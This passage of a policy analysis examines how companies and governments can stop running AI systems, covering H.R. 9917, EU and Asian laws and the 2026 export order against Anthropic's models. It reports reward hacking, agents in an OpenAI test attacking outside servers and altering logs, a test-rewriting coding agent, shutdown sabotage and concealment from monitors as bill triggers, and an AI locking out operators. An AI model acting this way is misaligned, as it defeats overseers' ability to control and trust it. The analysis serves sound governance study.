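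Anthropic has also stopped particular activities on its own initiative. In a post of 31 August, *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model trains). Perez notes that the company disclosed two earlier measures at the same time. In February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In April it had frozen the environments for its production models. Anthropic had announced neither measure when it happened, so companies have probably made other pauses that outsiders don't know about.

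Stopping an activity spares customers, and a company can usually do it without breaching a contract. But staff have to know which jobs belong to the activity. In July, OpenAI belatedly discovered a model version it had overlooked, which suggests that identifying those jobs can be difficult.

### What the developers' own policies promise

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow more dangerous. Perez claims that none of these frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running, and the passages he quotes support his claim.

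| Framework | Version Perez read | What the company undertakes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | It will delay development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about its competitors |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | It will withhold a model before deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | It will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards |

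Companies can plan for withdrawing a system that is already in use. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, if the company could not adequately protect a model that had crossed a danger threshold, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, which is more general, calls for developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long that would take to reach every endpoint. It also includes discontinuing a system as one option when evidence shows that the system is unfit for its purpose.

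Companies also make promises outside these frameworks. OpenAI says staff should pause an activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule applies to running agents, but OpenAI published it in a post 16 months after the framework that Perez read. All three developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable.

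That commitment does cover models already on the market, so Perez's claim is right about the companies' own frameworks but not about everything they have promised. Each signatory still judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. If it has published a model's weights, as Google and OpenAI have for some of their models, a recall can reach only the copies whose holders cooperate.

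## When may a government order a stop?

Companies that assess their own risks may underestimate them, so it matters whether a government can overrule them. No American law gives an official a general power to halt a running AI system, but the government still got its way twice in the summer of 2026. It used export-control law against Anthropic's two models, and it asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

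President Trump has chosen not to create a formal power to order a stop. His Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommends internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Perez finds nothing in the accord about halting a system.

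The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), now before the U.S. Congress, takes the opposite approach. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

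The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue any stop order, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

A *covered technology* is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 83 days. Because the threshold is in dollars, it permits more computing as prices fall. If the price halved, a developer could run the same chips for about 167 days before the law applied.

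A *covered entity* has to meet three conditions. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. Together with its affiliates, it also earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial operators are exempt. The furniture shop meets the first condition, because its agents incorporate the developer's model, but falls far short of the third. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes a partner at the law firm Reed Smith who calls the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expects few companies to reach it.

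The revenue condition may exempt developers of new models at first, because the phrase "from such technology" is ambiguous. If the $500 million has to come from one particular model, the developer of a model that went on sale in June 2026 stays outside the law until at least January 2027, because that model earned nothing in 2025. The exemption would cover the months when people know least about the model's faults. If revenue from all the company's covered models counts together, this gap disappears. The Secretary could settle the matter, since the bill requires new rules on both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

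### What the Secretary could order, and after what

A second set of rules, also due within 90 days, would require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern". Suspending the furniture shop's account would stop its four hundred agents without affecting the bank or the school. Suspending a "use pattern" could affect accounts across customers, for example every account that uses the model to scan for one software flaw.

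When writing these rules, the Secretary has to consider a graduated scale of measures, including moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department would have up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, so companies might have to build their switches before they saw the standards.

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a *covered incident* has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

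- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

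The examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

The second trigger requires deaths or heavy losses, but the fourth requires no harm. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes could arguably meet the fourth, by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The main protection against a drastic response to something so minor is the requirement that the ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Closing a company's whole service over one rewritten test would be hard to defend. The first trigger isn't limited to machines, so an employee who obstructed a shutdown might set it off.

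In another respect, the power is narrower than its supporters suggest. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. The government can issue an order only after an incident has happened. Concealment and sabotage count as incidents, so officials need not wait for casualties.

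The sponsors also claim that the bill addresses the problem behind the June export-control directive, but that seems doubtful. The government's stated concern was a way of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards, and a human user who tricks a model does not fit any of the four triggers well.

### The petition, the court and the fines

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify that the company has done so by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress.

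Suppose an order reaches a developer at noon on Monday 1 March. The developer can petition the Secretary to reconsider until noon on Wednesday, but its system stays stopped in the meantime. If it petitions at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has until 30 April, 60 days after the order, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for a review, and apparently need not wait for the Secretary's answer. The bill sets no deadline for the court, and until the court acts, only the Secretary, who issued the order, is reviewing it.

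Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher fine deters the biggest developers least. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model makes about $1.4 million a day, so it would lose far less by obeying an order than by paying the maximum fine. One that earns $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day, so it would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can seek a court order, and few large companies would want to fight that in court.

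Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose shutdown control failed when an emergency order arrived might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it within 30 days.

The bill does not specify how long an order lasts, what the company must show to resume, or who decides whether the problem has been fixed. If an order lapsed after, say, two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with new reasons, that would fix much of this. It would also encourage officials to decide early what evidence they want.

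### An unreleased model, a test and somebody else's servers

Many of the most worrying incidents so far have involved models that were not on sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude a model still in development. The text is less clear, because any AI system above the computing threshold is a covered technology, and the condition about offering the technology to others is in the definition of the company. A developer that qualifies through its commercial models might therefore also have shutdown duties for its unreleased ones. But the definition of the company uses the words "such technology" throughout, as if one system had to meet every condition, so the reading that excludes unreleased models is more natural.

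The bill also excludes events that happen in *red-teaming* "or other structured testing" from its covered incidents. It defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and treating each success as an emergency would discourage them from looking. But the exclusion becomes a problem when a test stops being contained.

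That is what happened in July. The agents' conduct otherwise fits the triggers easily, since they pursued a goal OpenAI hadn't intended and altered what their logs showed. But OpenAI was testing them at the time, in what it called "an internal evaluation". A government lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's live servers does not take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing".

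The bill might also not have covered the models involved. The internal research model behind most of the attack had never been on sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which joined in, had no revenue from 2025 because it came out only that summer. On a strict reading, the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, though the government would have had an arguable case on a generous one. The sponsors could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

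Even clear coverage would have done little to halt the attack. Nobody connected it with OpenAI until 20 July, a week after it ended, so the Secretary would not have known whom to order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but OpenAI disclosed this one publicly the day after making the connection. The duty to maintain a working shutdown might have mattered more, since OpenAI had trouble finding every model version it wanted to shut down.

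When someone other than the developer hosts the model, whether the bill covers the host depends on what the host sells. A cloud company appears to be a covered entity if it offers customers a developer's model as part of its own service and earns $500 million from it. A company that only rents machines to the developer is not covered, so if the developer couldn't or wouldn't comply, the bill would give the Secretary no power to order the host to act. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

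Copies on a customer's own machines are harder still. California's vetoed SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but H.R. 9917 has no such wording. Anthropic says it cannot shut down a model it has handed to the Pentagon, so unless the rules made an exception, it might have a duty it could not fulfil. Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect weights that anyone can download, according to an article on his office's website. However, a company that sold access to such a model on its own servers would still seem to meet the definition.

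*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if a developer were unable to act, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identified hardware, but even then officials would realistically have to go to court if the companies refused to cooperate. Officials might also struggle to locate the machines, and backup generators or batteries might keep them running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals settle who should decide on a stop but neglect how to carry it out. H.R. 9917 is a partial exception because it would require companies to build the means to stop a system, but it makes no provision for those means failing.

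### Governments that already have a power

The European Union's AI Act gives stop powers to two kinds of authority. National *market surveillance authorities*, which enforce product rules, deal with AI systems. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act adequately, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system itself. If the national measure is found to be justified, Article 81 requires every other member state to restrict the system too.

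Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The European Commission's role under this article is limited to deciding whether the national measure was justified and proposing others, so other countries have no automatic duty to follow the national measure.

Fifteen working days, or three weeks, suits a defective product better than an agent that is emptying a bank account. The powers resemble those for taking faulty goods off the market, and they cover a running system only because the Act's definition of recall includes disabling its use. No authority can operate the "stop" procedure that Article 14 requires companies to build. According to Perez, Article 82 has applied since 2 August 2026. Authorities probably have little use for Article 82 yet, because the requirements for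 high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Commission itself supervises *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Article 93 allows it to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. This power is the closest European counterpart to H.R. 9917, and it does not depend on an incident or a revenue threshold. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the flat American fine, the maximum rises with the company's turnover, reaching €600 million for a turnover of €20 billion.

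Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The advantage of this trigger is that it depends on the danger and doesn't require a company's report or a proven breach.

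The weakness is technical, because the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one couldn't comply with a binding request to use it, and would presumably plead good cause. Perez objects that a power spread over every agency, with no dedicated institution behind it, could hardly meet a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests that the practical work is unfinished. That law also lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

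| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | EU AI Act, Articles 79–82 | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Korea, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Secretary of Homeland Security | National market surveillance authority | European Commission | Head of any central government agency |
| Target | Large developers' costly AI systems, down to one account | AI systems on the market or in use | General-purpose models | Intelligent information services |
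| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A risky system, whether or not it breaks the rules | The Commission finds the measure necessary | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | National courts; the Commission checks contested measures | EU courts | Recipient may refuse for good cause |
| Restart conditions | None | Implied: correct the breach or remove the risk | No specific rule | No specific rule |
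| Status, December 2026 | In committee | In force, but most high-risk requirements are not | In force | In force |

Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who must stop an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail in these duties. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 to 18 months to comply, but the state can request that a system be stopped during that period if it determines that the system could cause serious harm.

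China's rules mostly concern what a service publishes. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct illegal content or the case is serious. Newer measures, in force since July 2026, require providers of AI that imitates human companionship to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. Few other laws in force specify what to save.

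Britain has no statute specific to AI. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points to the Export Control Act 2002, which could cover AI as a technology with both civil and military uses. The Act is mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, so it would not directly stop a British company from using a dangerous system at home. A member of Parliament has proposed amending forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control.

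### Other American proposals

California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient the power to halt anything, so a police department that received such a report might have no better option than to contact the developer.

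On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's executive order mainly directs state agencies, so this one seems to be a step towards a stop power rather than a power itself. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among recent proposals, along with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. They note that some of the recent proposals, but not all, would let officials order companies to use their switches.

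The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose a much wider stop. Under the terms described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced AI system (generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations) or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Congress would order the stop itself, and no official would first have to find that anything had gone wrong.

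H.R. 9917 targets systems on the market and is unclear about unreleased ones. The Sanders and Casar bill would halt development but apparently leave released models running. It sets conditions for resuming development, but a hostile administration could prolong the pause indefinitely by not hiring staff. Both versions remain in committee.

California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, shows what a restart condition might look like at the smallest scale. If a user of a companion chatbot made two credible statements of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the second statement and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the company, so the company would have made that decision itself.

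### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and the Vietnamese law. A provision counts if it gives someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to carry one out or make one possible. An order to cease a violation counts if obeying it might mean closing the service. Measures that cut off a single user do not count, nor do bills.

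The ratio depends heavily on how one counts the instruments. Thirteen of the forty are state statutes on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. If they count as one, the total falls to 28 and the share with a binding requirement rises from under a fifth to a quarter. Twelve more are international documents, technical standards and corporate policies, most of which could never bind anyone by themselves. That leaves 16 national and regional instruments, again counting the chatbot statutes as one, and seven of them have a binding requirement. Binding requirements are less rare on this count, although Perez chose the instruments himself and says the list is probably not exhaustive.

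His findings about content don't depend on the denominator. Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for closing a service or ending a right to use it. None of the seven fully explains how different parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. The exclusion of single-user measures also matters to anyone who wants narrow stops, because the ability to suspend one dangerous account is among the most useful that H.R. 9917 would require companies to have.

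### Abuse, false assurance and dependent services

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 clearly specifies who can order one. It is much less clear about when a shutdown is justified, because "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe almost any malfunction.

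Such vagueness worries people who expect officials to abuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls a mandated switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and sees it as a threat to free speech. The article also cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of similar fears. The Pentagon dispute gives the worry some weight, because a federal judge found that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

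The sponsors reply that the government already stops AI systems, and does it badly. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The resulting directive remains unpublished, whereas H.R. 9917 would require a finding of fact, consultation, a report to Congress and access to a court. Anthropic contested the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The sponsors' reply seems right but incomplete. The bill leaves export-control law untouched, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use that law again.

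Thierer also doubts that a mandated switch would work. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly against a cyber intrusion, and he predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the official standard and doing no more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorses the bill, answers that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. A minimum standard would improve on that.

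The bill's text gives some support to Thierer's objection, because the only mandatory check on a company's shutdown comes after an order, once the company confirms that it has complied. The Secretary could investigate earlier, but the bill doesn't require a drill. A yearly test on a live system, with an independent observer and a record of how long each step took, would make the assurance much more reliable.

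In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists warn that kill switches would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure. They would prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. In their opening scenario, an AI disables air traffic control and locks out the people trying to stop it by changing the passwords on its own servers, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. A working switch carries a different danger, because hospitals and power companies that depend on the model would lose it at the same moment as everyone else. Anyone who stole control of the switch could cause the same loss deliberately.

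The bill partly accounts for this problem. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when deciding what capabilities companies must have, and may require them to have a way to move dependent work to a backup. But the clause on emergency orders requires an order to be proportionate only to the incident, and does not mention the harm the stop would do. An official facing a serious incident could therefore order a full shutdown and call it proportionate without asking which hospitals would lose service. Adding a duty to weigh that harm and choose the narrowest stop likely to work would answer much of the objection without adding much burden.

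Finally, Thierer worries that heavy regulation could hold American developers back, as he believes it did with commercial drones, while Chinese developers aren't bound by American law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, expects the bill to help American developers compete, because customers will trust a product whose maker can stop it. Neither offers much evidence about AI. The direct cost is probably modest, since the thresholds limit the bill to very large companies, most of which have commercial reasons to build account-level controls anyway. An unjustified shutdown would cost far more, which is another reason the review procedure matters.

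The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of voters' views on who should be allowed to order a shutdown, which is the more contentious half of the bill.

### Prospects in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

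The next Congress looks friendlier to AI regulation. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and prefers "self-policing". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with full attendance Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan interest in several areas of AI policy but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

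Congress also has to decide how far states may set their own rules. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits and incident reporting, would bar states from adding duties in those areas. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. If Congress set such a limit and extended it to shutdowns, California could lose the chance to build its own kill switch before the federal government had one.

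## Can a stop order work across borders?

No legislature can overrule both the United States and France in the way that Congress can overrule California on AI. Officials generally cannot enforce an order in another country without that country's consent. But they can order a company in their own country to cut off people abroad, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called government officials about its researchers' report of a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies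 also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The threat of criminal charges, reported in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, gave Anthropic good reason to hurry.

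The letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices, though not permanent residents. Anthropic had no such licence, so the requirement worked as an immediate ban, although the letter did not order a shutdown as such.

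To obey without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by both location and citizenship. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered both sending a model outside the United States and releasing it to a foreign national inside the country. An internet address roughly indicates a user's location, but not her citizenship. Business accounts are harder still. If the furniture shop were American, with a Canadian stock manager and a Brazilian customer in the chat window, someone would have to decide which of them counted as the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

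The overreach therefore mostly affected people in the United States. The order did cover a British user in London who lost access to Fable, even though he was outside American territory. A US citizen in Ohio lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's side comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have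 happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said no outside tester had found a *universal* bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

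Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. It said that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, also thought that the government had overreacted, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

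The evidence so far supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was. But the government had a better argument than the report alone suggests, because Fable and Mythos share a model, and Anthropic considers Mythos better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official who learns of one minor bypass may reasonably worry about the next, and that would justify demanding a quick repair. Whether it justified a worldwide cut-off depends largely on what Anthropic was told on Friday morning and whether it refused to act, and neither side has published a record of those conversations.

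### Is using a model an export?

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never nearly this broadly.

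The letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote before the text was public that export-control law offered at least a plausible basis. Lawyers who had seen the text found several weaknesses.

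The main difficulty is that people who use Fable over the internet never receive the model. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use under export law. Commerce would hardly need this change if it already had the power, and the bill was still pending in June.

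Commerce might reply that remote use can amount to a transfer through *distillation*, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation alone therefore seems a weak basis for treating every conversation with a model as an export.

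As another route, Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's dangerous answers as controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. But the letter imposed its requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers. The theory would also depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked, because a control on dangerous answers justifies banning all foreign use only if the filters can't reliably block those answers.

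The worldwide scope also fits the second provision badly, since that provision concerns particular countries. A letter limited to those countries would have been easier to defend, but it might have changed very little, because Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out voluntarily, according to Axios. The order's main additional effect was on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

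No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again.

### A power without a standard

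Rozenshtein's strongest criticism is that the power lacks rules for its use. He calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The procedure Commerce used did not require officials to specify in advance how severe a bypass must be, whether other models' abilities matter, or what repair would be enough.

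Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for much the same information in a letter of 18 June, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Its twelve questions included which tests supported the decision, whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, and who could restore access and on what criteria. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

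Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied a phone call had prompted the order and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the President's June executive order. That path is hard to call voluntary when declining it may lead to a worldwide licence requirement.

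The way the order ended supports Rozenshtein's complaint. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos at organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. This second letter was much easier to carry out than the first because Anthropic knows which organisations are its customers and could restore their accounts without asking anyone for a passport.

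On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. In his announcement, he referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing, and faster warnings about bypasses. These promises may be worthwhile, but most had little to do with fixing the bypass Amazon had found. Without restart conditions set in advance, a company under a stop order can't tell which concessions the law requires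 and which it is making only to get its product back.

### What the order did abroad

The order turned an American security decision into an immediate problem for countries that had no part in it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. According to The Decoder, the European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory". *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) treats the episode as a step towards making it normal for a government to cut off foreign users.

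Europe had few ways to respond quickly. Nolan cites official estimates that the European Union depends on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed laws whose aims included tripling the Union's data-centre capacity over five to seven years. More data centres might eventually help, but they don't give Europe a model as capable as Fable. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested concentrating on smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

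The order also did not cover rival products. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does and that American export controls can't restrict their supply. A hostile user who lost Fable could have switched to one of them. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argued that unilateral control may give Washington more influence at first but encourages allies to depend less on American AI, which reduces the reach of later orders.

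### Cruise and the California state line

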